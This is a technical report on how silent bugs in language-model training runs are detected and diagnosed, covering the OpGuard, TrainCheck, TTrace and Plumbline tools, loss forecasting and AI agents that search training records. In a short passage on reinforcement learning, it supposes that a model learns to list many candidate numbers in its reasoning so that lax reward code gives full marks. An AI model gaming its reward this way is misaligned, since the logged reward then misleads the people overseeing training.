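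ByteDance's bug was in the backward pass of the embedding layer. When a token appears several times in a batch, many threads add gradients to that token's row of numbers at once. Suppose a total is 5, and one thread has to add 2 and another 3. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, the total ends up as 7 or 8 instead of 10. A bug like this, where the result depends on which operation finishes first, is called a race. This one affected only a few rows, and only with rare patterns of tokens.

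At step 3,080, the race condition corrupted a few gradient values on one GPU, and the optimizer used them to update that GPU's part of the embedding table. At step 3,081, the model read the damaged weights and passed the error on to the other GPUs in the same tensor-parallel group, and from there to later layers.

At step 3,081, the loss differed from that of a correct run by 0.00001, or about two parts in a million at a loss of around 4.5. A log that prints four decimal places would not show a difference this small. The gradient norm differed by less than 0.000002. Over the next few hundred steps, the gap in the loss was still only around a thousandth. In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues describe an alert on the gradient norm as the first sign of the bug, but their table of cases lists a clean gradient norm and a diverging loss. They don't measure how much the bug would have harmed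 the finished model.

Detection was probably quick, since the alert also came little more than 3,000 steps into the run. Diagnosis was slow for two reasons. The race depended on timing, so when the developers repeated the run, the symptoms appeared at different steps (around step 1,535 in one later run) and in different layers. The developers also concentrated on the forward pass in which the symptoms appeared, but the race had happened in the backward pass of the previous step. As with GPT-4.5, the faulty code was in PyTorch, where it had been for seven years.

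### Comparing two runs bit for bit

Engineers often investigate a suspect run by comparing it with a reference run. But two correct runs rarely match exactly, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, just above 256, bfloat16 can represent only every second whole number. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

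The usual answer is to ignore differences below some tolerance. But a difference of 0.0001 might be harmless in one layer and a sign of a serious bug in another, and ByteDance's race began with a smaller one. OpGuard instead removes the harmless sources of variation and then requires an exact match:

1. Both runs start from the same checkpoint, with the same data order, random seeds and optimizer records. The engineers also fix the order in which the libraries and the network add up numbers.
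2. OpGuard runs a few steps of each version and picks out the operations that any correct version of the model has to perform, such as a linear layer or an attention block.
3. The engineers then repeat the suspect stretch of training. Before and after each of these operations, OpGuard reduces the numbers going in and coming out to a short fingerprint.
4. It lines up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for operations that one version merges or performs in a slightly different order.
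5. It reports the first pair that doesn't match, after checking the full data byte by byte.

The fingerprint uses XOR, the operation in Marin's new shuffle. Combining 0110, 1010 and 0011 gives 1111. If one bit changes and the last number becomes 0010, the result is 1110. The fingerprint stays the same size however many numbers go into it, which makes the method practical. Saving all the numbers in full would have made training about 3,000 times slower. A plain XOR misses some errors, such as two rows trading places, although a later operation would usually turn that mistake into a visible difference.

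OpGuard deliberately does not control thread timing. Correct code should give the same answer whichever thread finishes first, so if everything else is fixed and the results still differ, a race condition is a likely explanation. In the embedding case, an early version of OpGuard did not cover the faulty backward kernel, so it instead reported the next operation that read the damaged weights. The engineers needed only a one-line change and one more test to trace the error to its source.

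However, the method can't find damage that the checkpoint already contains, because both runs start from the same checkpoint. SmolLM3's duplicated weights, for instance, would have been in both copies, and every fingerprint could have matched. The method also can't detect leaked test questions, because both runs read the same data. Zhou and colleagues describe a related failure, in which an error in preparing the data changed the model's input before the first operation that OpGuard could compare.

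### Results in production

ByteDance's engineers brought 20 failures to OpGuard that they had not been able to resolve with simpler methods, and it led them to the faulty operation each time. Zhou and colleagues give times for the 11 cases with reliable records. These are six of them:

| Cause | Diagnosis by hand | Diagnosis with OpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware error in routing a token to its experts | 14 days | 30 minutes |
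| Race in a fused embedding kernel | 8 days | 5 minutes |
| Race in PyTorch's embedding kernel (step 3,080) | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Missing synchronization in an attention kernel | 4 days | 10 minutes |
| Optimizer's step variable overwritten after a restart | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Mismatched histogram bins in expert routing | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

Across all 11 cases, the median time was four days by hand and five minutes with OpGuard. This comparison overstates OpGuard's advantage, because the times by hand run from the opening of a ticket to a proposed fix, while OpGuard's times are the engineers' own estimates of how long they needed to open the results, look at the first mismatch and confirm it. OpGuard's times also exclude rerunning the job, which takes 25 to 45 percent longer than usual in its standard mode and 80 to 95 percent longer when it covers every operation. If the bug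 appeared ten hours after the last good checkpoint, the engineers would wait at least twelve and a half hours before they could look at the results.

Even with that time added, most of these diagnoses would have been much faster. The researchers also tested whether exact comparison was necessary. When they stopped controlling the harmless variation and accepted differences of up to 0.001, OpGuard found the exact operation in only 7 of the 20 cases. With 40 checks placed by hand instead of automatically, it found the operation in 2. An older system called TTrace, which compares numbers within a tolerance, flagged 11 of the failures but only narrowed each to an average of about seven modules.

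Monitoring a run closely can also stop a race condition from occurring. In another test, the researchers made the GPUs wait for one another at each check, and four of the 20 bugs stopped occurring.

When a team first uses OpGuard on a new model, it typically flags 2 to 10 harmless mismatches, such as padding that no later step reads. Engineers need two or three minutes to recognize each one as harmless. Outside ByteDance's own software, OpGuard found the first faulty operation in 8 of 10 bugs that users had reported in public training libraries.

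Scale is a harder problem. ByteDance has used OpGuard on jobs with up to 512 processors, and engineers often try to reproduce a failure on fewer machines than the original run used. In one case, a failure from a run on 1,024 machines did not recur on 512 because the one faulty machine was not among them. A lighter version of OpGuard runs continuously, slows training by about 1 percent at most, and has found 21 machines that were silently producing wrong results after passing their manufacturers' tests. But that version looks for failing hardware. For software bugs, engineers start a comparison only after they notice a problem, so OpGuard speeds up diagnosis but does little to speed up detection. The 20 cases also can't show how many bugs at ByteDance went unnoticed.

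### Forecasting the loss when the trend changes

A forecast of the loss could help staff detect bugs when they have no reference run for comparison. Developers usually make the forecast by training several small models with the same recipe, fitting a curve to their losses and extending it to the planned size. If the large model's loss ends up well above the curve, something may be wrong. The forecast works best on text that the model can't have seen, and the GPT-4.5 team said the best such text they had was OpenAI's private code.

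In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of that code. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI's record was not meant for finding bugs and gives one figure per model, not a loss curve for each run, but it does show how quickly the expected loss can change.

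In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Suppose a developer had extended the old line to predict a model's loss one year later. The forecast would be a drop of 0.022, but at the new pace a bug-free model's loss would drop by 0.156. If a bug then raised the loss by 0.1, the model would still finish 0.056 below the current loss and beat the forecast, so the staff would have no reason to look for a bug that had cancelled nearly two-thirds of the year's progress. Conversely, if the developer extended the new line and progress fell back to the old pace, a bug-free model would miss its forecast by 0.134, and the staff might spend weeks looking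 for a nonexistent bug.

A given error also matters less at the faster pace. A bug that raised the loss by 0.01 would have set OpenAI back more than five months at the old pace, but only about three weeks at the new one.

OpenAI's staff know how much computation each model used and can train small versions of it, so they don't have to forecast from release dates. But a forecast from small models holds only while the training recipe stays the same. The GPT-4.5 team was surprised by how differently parts of its design scaled, and some changes it made during the run helped more than it expected. After a change like that, staff would need a new forecast, and they would have trouble separating the effect of the change from that of an error introduced at the same time.

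Outsiders are in a much weaker position. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart but wished it also showed the compute used to train each model. Without it, a disappointing loss may just mean a smaller training run. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on the data, GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5, released between the two, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. The post credits most of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after the pretraining stage, and notes that GPT-4.5 was a larger model. Someone who judged GPT-5.2 by its release date alone might have suspected a bad bug.

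The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have an average loss per token 11 percent higher. OpenAI acknowledged that the sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, which the blog's author doubted but did not rule out.

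Another possible reason for the long flat stretch comes from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), where a forum user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years' worth of research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain. The problems may not have been bugs, and nothing in the published figures points to one. But if all of those models shared a fault, forecasts based on them could have hidden it, as Marin's forecast could.

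### Errors that the pretraining loss can't show

Anthropic published its own pretraining loss record in December 2026, in response to OpenAI's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, so it can't reveal a mistake made there.

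The curves that staff watch during reinforcement learning may not reveal a bug either. For example, a model might write out its reasoning before answering, and reward code meant to check only the answer might give full marks if the correct number appears anywhere in the reasoning. If 40 of 100 attempts end with the right answer and another 15 mention it but end with a wrong one, the log will show an average reward of 0.55 instead of 0.40. As training continues, the model may learn to list many possible numbers in its reasoning. The logged reward would then rise further, and nothing on the curve would look like a fault. OLMo 2's rewards also rose while its tokenizer was wrong.

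Leaving out a dataset can be just as hard to see. If a dataset makes up a share s of the training text and has an average loss of Lₛ, dropping it changes the overall training loss from L to

(L − sLₛ) / (1 − s)

assuming that the model predicts the remaining text equally well. With an overall loss of 2.0, a dataset that makes up 1 percent of the text and has a loss of 2.5 would lower the curve by about 0.005 if someone forgot to include it. The staff would see a slight improvement, if they saw anything. The missing text might still have been the only material that taught the model some particular skill or rule of behavior.

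Simple checks can catch both mistakes. A second person can write the reward code independently and compare its scores with those from the original code on a few hundred answers. A short script can compare the datasets the job loaded with the planned list.

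## Whether automated checks and AI agents find such bugs sooner

Engineers can write checks like these only for mistakes they have thought of. Since 2025, several research groups have tried more systematic methods. Some tools learn rules from programs that worked, others compare a training job with a trusted version of the same calculation, and one team had AI agents search its training records. On bugs that researchers deliberately reproduced, using the tools was much faster than waiting for the loss to change. There is much less evidence from live pretraining runs, and none of these groups timed its method against experienced staff watching the same run.

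### Rules learned from working programs

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to look for broken rules inside each training step. One such rule is that a call to the optimizer should change the model's weights. Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, argue that the signals teams usually watch are too coarse and noisy to catch many errors. TrainCheck works out its rules in four steps:

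1. Engineers run a training program they trust, such as a tutorial. TrainCheck records the function calls and a short fingerprint of each array of weights.
2. It generates candidate rules from five templates. For example, two values must always match, one call must always happen during another, or a group of calls must follow a fixed order.
3. It checks each candidate against the recordings and separates the cases where the rule held from those where it failed.
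4. It looks for a condition that is true in every case where the rule held and false in every case where it failed. If it finds one, it keeps the rule with that condition attached. Otherwise it discards the rule.

The last step matters for a bug like BLOOM's. Under tensor parallelism, each rank holds a different slice of most layers, so the candidate rule "weights match across GPUs" failed 38 times in the recordings for every time it held. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found the right condition, which is that weights must match across tensor-parallel ranks if the software has labeled them `tensor_model_parallel=False`, meaning that it does not split them. A run on two GPUs was enough to learn this. The example program used an older FP16 optimizer, but the rule still applied to the new one.

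When the researchers reproduced the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect at step 2, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch at step 3. It requires an exact match, so it reports even a difference of 10⁻⁸ in a single weight. In the real run, it would probably have reported the mismatch on the first day instead of the tenth.

### What 18 out of 20 means

In a test on 20 real silent errors, TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the error taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two, both in models that had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck's alarms identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close to it in the other eight.

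TrainCheck missed a bug that made a program miscount its steps and stop training early, and another that made a program save a faulty checkpoint. It doesn't track ordinary numbers, such as a step count, or variables that exist only inside one function.

A 90 percent detection rate is probably too optimistic for new bugs. The researchers used the survey of 88 errors to help choose their templates, and six of the 20 test cases came from the same survey, including the BLOOM bug that motivated the project. They also needed errors they could reproduce on a server with at most eight small GPUs. The test could not include bugs that nobody had explained or that appeared only on thousands of GPUs.

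The results also depended on the programs TrainCheck learned from. When it learned from two recordings of the same program under different settings, it caught on average 91 percent of the errors it could catch, compared with 76 percent when it learned from five tutorials chosen at random. Only one of the 15 DeepSpeed tutorials trained a mixture of experts, so a random selection often left TrainCheck with no rules for that kind of model. A laboratory with a new architecture and its own training code may not have a suitable program for TrainCheck to learn from.

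After TrainCheck had learned rules from five or six programs, its false-alarm rate was below 2 percent on 63 others without known bugs. That rate appears to be a percentage of the rules, not of the alarms. Six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, so even 2 percent could mean 60 false alarms. The researchers cut the number of rules to 100 by focusing on functions that were less thoroughly tested or more likely to change.

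In one investigation of a new bug, TrainCheck raised 100 alarms, of which 52 were real. The user had given the optimizer the wrong copy of the weights, and 33 alarms pointed to the same missing optimizer call. An engineer could dismiss another 26 together, because they were all false alarms about a function that the user's model didn't need. TrainCheck raised them because it had learned its rules from a very different model.

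With 100 rules, TrainCheck typically slowed training by less than 2 percent, although one toy program took 1.6 times as long. A 2 percent slowdown would have added 20,000 GPU-hours to BLOOM's million. The team used about 92,000 GPU-hours in the ten days before it noticed the bug, though most of that training was still usable. Checking this particular rule could take much less compute, since comparing the LayerNorm copies once an hour would also have caught the drift on the first day.

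TrainCheck can't follow code that PyTorch's compiler has rewritten, or the details of calculations in languages other than Python. In the survey, compilers and mathematical operations together caused a fifth of the errors. TrainCheck can still catch some of these through their effects on the weights, but it can't detect a slightly wrong sum, so OpenAI's `torch.sum` bug would have been hard for it to catch.

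A simpler approach is to test the model before training begins. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes 18 checks that need only a model and one batch of data, and typically take about a second in total. They caught 78 percent of the bugs that Gwardys inserted into 191 models not used to develop the tool. But they could detect only three of the 18 real errors in TrainCheck's public collection. Most of the rest were in the code around the model, including the compiler, data loading and communication between GPUs. A high score on inserted bugs is therefore weak evidence that a tool would catch the kinds of errors found in training logbooks.

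### Comparing a split model with an unsplit one

TTrace, a tool from 2025, automatically compares a model split across GPUs with the same model on a single GPU. It runs one training step on each version and compares the activations, gradients and updated weights. It gives each array the same name in both versions. It uses that name to seed the array's random numbers, so both versions start from identical values. It joins the slices from different GPUs before comparing them, and reports a conflict if copies that should be identical differ.

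The developers' main example is a bug in splitting the embeddings across GPUs. Each GPU holds the embeddings for some of the tokens and should output zeros for the others, so that adding the GPUs' outputs gives the right embedding for every token. The faulty code incorrectly applied the mask that produces these zeros. When the developers trained a correct and a faulty version, the losses took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3 percent. TTrace found the bug in one step, in 54 seconds. The comparison somewhat exaggerates TTrace's advantage, because staff with a reliable reference curve could notice a gap smaller than 3 percent. Without such a curve, they might not notice the bug at all.

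Rounding makes even correct versions differ slightly, so TTrace estimates how much difference to allow:

1. It runs the single-GPU version and records each layer's output.
2. It changes the input by a tiny random amount, about the size of a rounding error, and runs the same version again. The change in each layer's output shows how much a small error normally grows by that point.
3. It compares the split version with the original single-GPU run and reports a bug if the difference is much larger than the tiny change produced.

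For example, if the tiny change alters layer 20's output by 1 percent, a split version that differs by 1.5 percent is probably correct, but one that differs by 40 percent is not. The developers also proved, under some assumptions, that the expected rounding error in a newly initialized transformer grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In the two bugs they studied closely, the errors were about a hundred times the precision of the number format, while rounding errors stayed close to that precision. Some bugs are less obvious, and TTrace missed nine of ByteDance's 20 production failures.

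TTrace found all 11 known bugs that its developers had reproduced from the public records of two NVIDIA libraries. It also found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. One of the new bugs, like BLOOM's, caused copies of LayerNorm weights to differ.

The single-GPU version has to fit in memory, so developers of a very large model would have to test a smaller version or move some of the work to the CPU. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using formal proof to check that a plan for dividing a model gives the same result as the undivided version. It verified the plans for Llama 3 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. But a correct plan doesn't guarantee that the GPU code carries it out correctly or that the starting weights are right.

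### Testing each part of a training job

Amazon uses Plumbline to test training jobs before a team commits to a full run. Wen and colleagues designed it to compare each part of a job with a reference that the code under test did not produce. The checks fall into three groups:

- Lifecycle checks cover the steps around the model's main calculations, such as preparing text, updating weights and saving checkpoints. Before loading a model, for instance, Plumbline fills every weight with "not a number", so any weight that the loader skips is easy to see.
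- Architecture checks train the first few layers for one step and compare the gradients with those from the model's official code, which runs on a CPU with 32-bit numbers.
- Convergence checks train the whole model briefly, including 100 steps on each of three datasets, and test whether it follows its recipe and remains stable.

For the gradients, Plumbline calculates a relative error:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

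Here g is the gradient from the job and g_ref is the reference. A component fails if s is more than four times the normal noise. Plumbline measures the noise both by repeating the same job and by running the reference with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and uses the larger result. Components without known defects reached as much as 3.44 times the noise, so the limit could not be lowered much to catch milder defects without failing some of them. Wen and colleagues report that the defective steps that failed had errors of at least 4.35 times the noise. This is weak evidence that the check catches defects reliably, because anything that fails must be above four and the figure leaves out defects that passed.

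In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems while testing five models in three training frameworks. Thirty-two were silent.

| First found by | All problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle checks | 26 | 23 |
| Architecture checks | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Convergence checks | 21 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

The checks on individual parts found 29 of the 32 silent problems first. The convergence checks found 21 problems first, but only one of them was silent. The definitions partly explain this split. A silent problem lets the run continue without an error while the loss falls, and the convergence checks mainly detect runs that stop, stall or become unstable.

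The checks also don't test whether the loss is reasonable. One model's loader transposed a set of matrices, swapping their rows and columns. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the check. An engineer who knew what loss to expect could have spotted the problem immediately.

Other silent problems would have been harder to see:

- At a learning rate of 0.000005, 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not, because the optimizer stored them in bfloat16. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000005 disappears in rounding.
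- Some weights received eight times their proper gradient because the software added the results from eight GPUs twice. AdamW largely cancels a constant factor like this, so the loss would give little warning.
- After a restart, an optimizer lost its count of completed steps. AdamW uses this count to correct its running averages early in training. If the count restarted at one with BLOOM's settings, the first update would be about 2.2 times too large. In Amazon's test, the loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by as much as 3.7 percent, compared with at most 0.02 percent between repeated uninterrupted runs.

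All five models already existed, so their developers' files and code could serve as references. A team pretraining a new model has no official version to compare it with. Amazon had this problem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model had no suitable reference code when the team tested it, so Plumbline could not check the gradients in its layers. Some checks would still work on a new model, such as comparing a saved checkpoint with the reloaded one or recalculating an optimizer update.

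### Agents with access to the training records

An AI coding agent operates Plumbline. It chooses the tests, runs them and looks for the causes of failures, but can't change the rules for passing. A second agent checks each finding against the raw records, and a human reviewer approves the plan and confirms the result. The first agent noticed the transposed matrices by reading the code while preparing the tests. It traced 50 of the 61 problems to the code responsible. Wen and colleagues don't compare the agent with engineers, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the agent and how much from the checks.

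In *No Second Run*, SII and Xinxu AI describe giving agents a larger role in pretraining the 801-30B model. The team collected the measurements, settings, code changes and test results from two pilot runs and the main run. Agents searched more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code and 106 settings for the causes of unusual behavior. The team resolved five problems in about a month:

- uneven use of the model's experts
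- weight and gradient norms that followed different trends in different parts of the model
- advertisements in the training text, which the pilot models had begun to reproduce
- abnormal scores in the routers that choose experts
- a change in the order of the training data after some restarts

The overall figure had hidden uneven routing in a few layers. The team measured imbalance with MaxVio, which is normally the busiest expert's load divided by an equal share, minus one. The model copies an architecture in which each layer sends every token to 8 of 128 experts, so an equal share is one-sixteenth of the tokens. In the second pilot, layer 15's MaxVio had passed 14 by 3 trillion tokens. On the usual definition, one expert was processing about 94 percent of the tokens in that layer. If two layers scored 14 and the other 46 scored 0.5, the average would be only about 1.1.

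The agents traced the routing problem to a change in the code for the load-balancing penalty and its interaction with the optimizer. The team then reduced the penalty and the learning rate, and changed the optimizer for the routers. For the main run, it also calculated the penalty over the whole batch instead of over each small part, and stopped applying weight decay to normalization weights and biases. These changes reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. Layer 15's MaxVio was about 5 at 3 trillion tokens, but it later rose sharply and stayed high.

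Because the team made these changes together, nobody knows which ones helped. The team exempted some parameters from weight decay in response to the abnormal router scores, but that does not show that weight decay caused them. The average benchmark score after a trillion tokens rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The team had also changed the training data, so this improvement doesn't show how much the agents' diagnoses helped.

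Layer 15's imbalance rose well before the main run's benchmark scores leveled off, and the team suggests that such measurements could give earlier warning. But this is one case, and later checkpoints still did better after extra training, so the imbalance may have done little harm.

The data-order problem was a clearer bug. It followed restarts with a different number of data-parallel copies. Suppose the job reads eight examples, numbered 0 to 7, four at a time. With two copies, one reads 0 to 3 and the other 4 to 7. Step 1 uses examples 0, 1, 4 and 5, and step 2 should use 2, 3, 6 and 7. If the job restarts after step 1 with four copies, each assigned two neighboring examples, step 2 uses the second example from each pair, which gives 1, 3, 5 and 7. The model trains on 1 and 5 twice and misses 2 and 6. *No Second Run* doesn't specify whether its loader repeated or skipped examples in this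 way. The team fixed the loader by restoring the previous job's order.

Agents also searched the data for the sources of strange outputs. A pilot model given only the word "deepseek" printed something resembling a secret access key and then repeated a block of configuration text. The agents wrote programs to search all 1,053 subsets of the training data for similar text and traced the output to poorly cleaned configuration files. People decided which cases to investigate first and whether to apply the proposed fixes.

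The team says such diagnoses can take months without this system. That is plausible, since few people could read so many records, but the estimate is based on experience rather than a comparison group. The team doesn't report how many hours its staff spent on the five problems or how many investigations failed. Only the data-order problem is clearly a coding error. The others involved settings, data quality or several causes at once.

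### Which of the logged bugs the tools could have caught

The table lists the most promising tool for some of the earlier bugs. These are judgments based on the tools' designs because, apart from the BLOOM reproduction, nobody has tested the tools on these bugs.

| Bug | Most promising check | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B's tensor parallelism error | TTrace | a small version on one GPU |
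| BLOOM's drifting LayerNorm copies | TrainCheck | a recording of a sound tensor-parallel run |
| BloombergGPT's misapplied weight decay | Plumbline's optimizer check | the exemption in the written recipe |
| OLMo 2's lost tokenizer rules | Plumbline's data check | the tokenizer from pretraining |
| SmolLM3's repeated seed | TrainCheck | a recording in which the ranks use different seeds |
| Marin 8B's wrong position settings | Plumbline's build check | Llama 3.1's configuration |
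| Marin 32B's missing update cap | Plumbline's optimizer check | a repeat of the check during the run |

TTrace would probably have missed SmolLM3's bug, even though it involved tensor parallelism. TTrace sets the starting weights of both versions it compares to its own random values, which would have replaced the duplicated weights. TrainCheck has a template for arguments that must differ between calls, and it caught a similar bug in which several data-loading processes shared a seed. To catch SmolLM3's bug, it would also have had to learn that seeds should differ within a pair of GPUs but match across the 192 copies of the model.

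A check of only the first optimizer update might have missed BLOOM's bug. AdamW's first update depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient, so the clipped and unclipped copies would have moved by nearly the same amount. A check that allowed for rounding could have accepted the difference.

These tools could not have caught several other errors. Marin's old shuffle read every item exactly once, as its formula required, so there was no violation to detect. GPT-3's filter failed before training began, and a correct training job would have processed the leaked test questions without any sign of a problem.

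A one-step test would be unlikely to catch the fault in GPT-4.5's run because the fault was rare. If it occurred once every 1,000 steps, the test would miss it 99.9 percent of the time, even with a perfect reference.

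## How the bugs were noticed and how long they lasted

Staff or users found nearly all the documented bugs without automated checkers, and few accounts include how long it took them. The table lists the confirmed bugs in these runs but leaves out hardware faults, instabilities, bugs that only stopped the job, and errors that a team caught before training on the affected code or data.

"Run completed" means how far training had got when someone noticed the bug, so it can be much larger than the delay. Marin's update cap was off for at most about 3 percent of the 32B run, but the run was about 42 percent complete when the team restored the cap.

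| Bug | First sign | How noticed | Detection delay | Diagnosis time | Run completed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B: tensor parallelism error | unknown | unknown | a few weeks at most | unknown | none of the full run | fixed code |
| BLOOM: LayerNorm gradients clipped on one rank only | copies of weights differed | accident | 10 days | up to 4 days | about 9% of days | fixed code, averaged copies |
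| BLOOM: workaround overwrote weights with their sum | crash on resuming | checkpoint test | about a day at most | under a day | found in a test | copied weights first |
| BigScience 13B: layer files ten times too large | file sizes | looking at saved files | unknown | unknown | unknown | fixed saving code |
| BloombergGPT: weight decay on LayerNorm gains | possibly shrinking gains | inspecting weights | probably over 8 days | unknown | unknown | restarted with ten other changes |
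| OLMo 2: z-loss versions behaved differently | curves separated | comparing two runs | unknown | unknown | unknown | discarded fork, retrained |
| OLMo 2: lost tokenizer rules | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | all chat training | retrained chat models |
| Open Instruct: ZeRO-2 discarded gradients | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | patched code |
| SmolLM3: data loader's growing index | throughput drops | throughput curve | hours | unknown | under 2% | replaced loader |
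| SmolLM3: sequences read in document order | noisy loss | loss curve | unknown | unknown | unknown | shuffled data on disk |
| SmolLM3: same seed on both GPUs | weak benchmark scores | comparison with SmolLM2 | about 2 days | under a day | about 9% of tokens | restarted |
| SmolLM3: deleted system messages | model ignored personas | chatting with the model | unknown | unknown | end of a trial run | fixed data code |
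| Marin 8B: wrong position settings | none | Hall noticed the settings | 2.7 trillion tokens | none needed | 21% | corrected during run |
| Marin 8B: reversed weight average | two sets of weights scored alike | unknown | unknown | unknown | 21 to 30% | corrected during run |
| Marin 32B: update cap switched off | unknown | unknown | up to 6,000 steps | unknown | about 42% | restored cap |
| Marin 32B: GSM8K test questions in data | very low GSM8K score | comparison with other models | up to 1.07 trillion tokens | unknown | up to 100% | repeated cooldown |
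| Marin 32B: weak shuffle | training loss shifted | loss curves | between almost none and 6.37 trillion tokens | unknown | 99% | repeated cooldown |
| Marin 535B: wrong norm calculation | norm collapsed | checking plots | unknown | unknown | none of the full run | rewrote calculation |
| GPT-3: filter failed on long documents | overlaps with benchmarks | second search of the text | up to 300 billion tokens | unknown | up to 100% | dropped or marked scores |
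| GPT-NeoX-20B: extra LayerNorm | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | too late to restart | kept it |
| TinyLlama: learning-rate scheduler | unknown | user discussion | probably under a month | unknown | probably under a third | corrected by version 1.1 |
| TinyLlama: 35% of data not loading | unknown | users' reports | probably 1 trillion tokens or more | unknown | about a third | fixed code, continued |
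| TinyLlama: too many end markers | unknown | rebuilding the dataset | unknown | unknown | unknown | removed a line of code |
| GPT-4.5: faulty sum | rare crashes and other symptoms | reading code | unknown | unknown | unknown | fixed the function |
| ByteDance: race in embedding kernel | gradient norm or loss | alert | up to about 3,000 steps | 5 days | unknown | unknown |
| PolyGLU: decay on activation preferences | unknown | unknown | about 10,000 steps | unknown | about 50% | exempted them, continued |
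| 801-30B: data order changed after restarts | unknown | unknown | unknown | within about a month | unknown | restored order |
| 120B model: spoiled checkpoint | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | went back 100 steps |

Thirteen of the 28 bugs have no recorded delay, and ten have only an upper or lower limit. The other five have estimates, one of which is just "hours".

Diagnosis times are even scarcer. Diagnosis was quickest when someone saw the wrong value directly. Marin 8B's bug needed no further diagnosis once Hall noticed the position settings, but ByteDance's developers had only a symptom and spent five days diagnosing it. Even an obvious symptom can be hard to trace. In one case collected by Jiang and colleagues, a bug in PyTorch's compiler could stop an entire model from updating. A developer whose program didn't record the loss at every step couldn't tell when the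 updates had stopped.

### Two delays of about 9 percent

The delays for BLOOM and SmolLM3 are among the best documented, and each was about 9 percent of the training run. BLOOM's delay was ten days in a run that Hugging Face puts at about three and a half months. SmolLM3's was one trillion tokens out of 11 trillion.

BLOOM's figure is a share of days and SmolLM3's is a share of tokens, so together they don't show that teams usually find serious bugs about a tenth of the way through a run. Measured in tokens, BLOOM's share was between 5 and 10 percent. BLOOM's bug also went unnoticed for five times as many days as SmolLM3's, but SmolLM3 processed roughly 30 to 60 times as many tokens before anyone noticed its bug.

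The reasons each bug was found when it was were also unrelated. BigScience's engineers came across the drifting weights by chance, while Hugging Face's team found its bug through normal monitoring. Teams found the other bugs in the table at points ranging from the first hours of training to 99 percent of the way through.

### What exposed the bugs

Staff noticed five of the bugs from abnormal curves: two data-loader faults in SmolLM3, the z-loss mismatch in OLMo 2, Marin's weak shuffle and ByteDance's race condition. In at least four cases, they could compare the curve with a reference such as a trial run, a parallel run or the validation loss.

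Staff can easily accept a bad curve as normal when they have nothing to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues describe a program that enlarged images to 1,024 pixels on each side instead of 224, giving the model about 21 times as many pixels to process. Each step took much longer, but the loss and accuracy kept changing. A developer who didn't know how long a step should take could have blamed the slowness on the model's size.

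Training curves are poor at revealing bugs that are present from the first step or that affect only a few weights. *TTrace* (2025) notes that the loss and gradient norm of a faulty program can look much like those of a correct one. The log lines that BigScience reproduces from BLOOM's training show the loss, gradient norm, learning rate, batch size, speed and number of skipped steps, but no comparison between copies of a weight on different GPUs. BigScience also ran an hourly script, but it checked only that the job was running or scheduled.

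Weak benchmark scores exposed SmolLM3's seeding error and Marin's leaked test questions. Both teams could tell the scores were weak by comparing them with other models' scores. Hugging Face recommends asking the developers of an open model for its intermediate checkpoints, so that a team without an older model of its own can make the same comparison. Benchmarks can catch a fault that has hurt the model's performance since the first step. They are less reliable for detecting leaked questions, which usually raise scores, because a high score is less likely to prompt an investigation.

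Bloomberg found its weight decay error by inspecting individual parameters, and Marin found the wrong norm calculation in its 535B trials the same way. This method works well for optimizer mistakes that barely affect the loss, but someone has to look at the affected weights, which in Bloomberg's case were only 0.002 percent of the total. It wouldn't normally reveal a fault in the data.

Saved checkpoints revealed two of BigScience's bugs. The first version of thomasw21's workaround crashed when a test tried to resume training, and the 13-billion-parameter model's layer files were suspiciously large. Merging checkpoints would eventually have revealed BLOOM's drifting weights too. But saving and reloading can't reveal a mistake that the software stores correctly, such as SmolLM3's duplicated weights, which would have reloaded without error.

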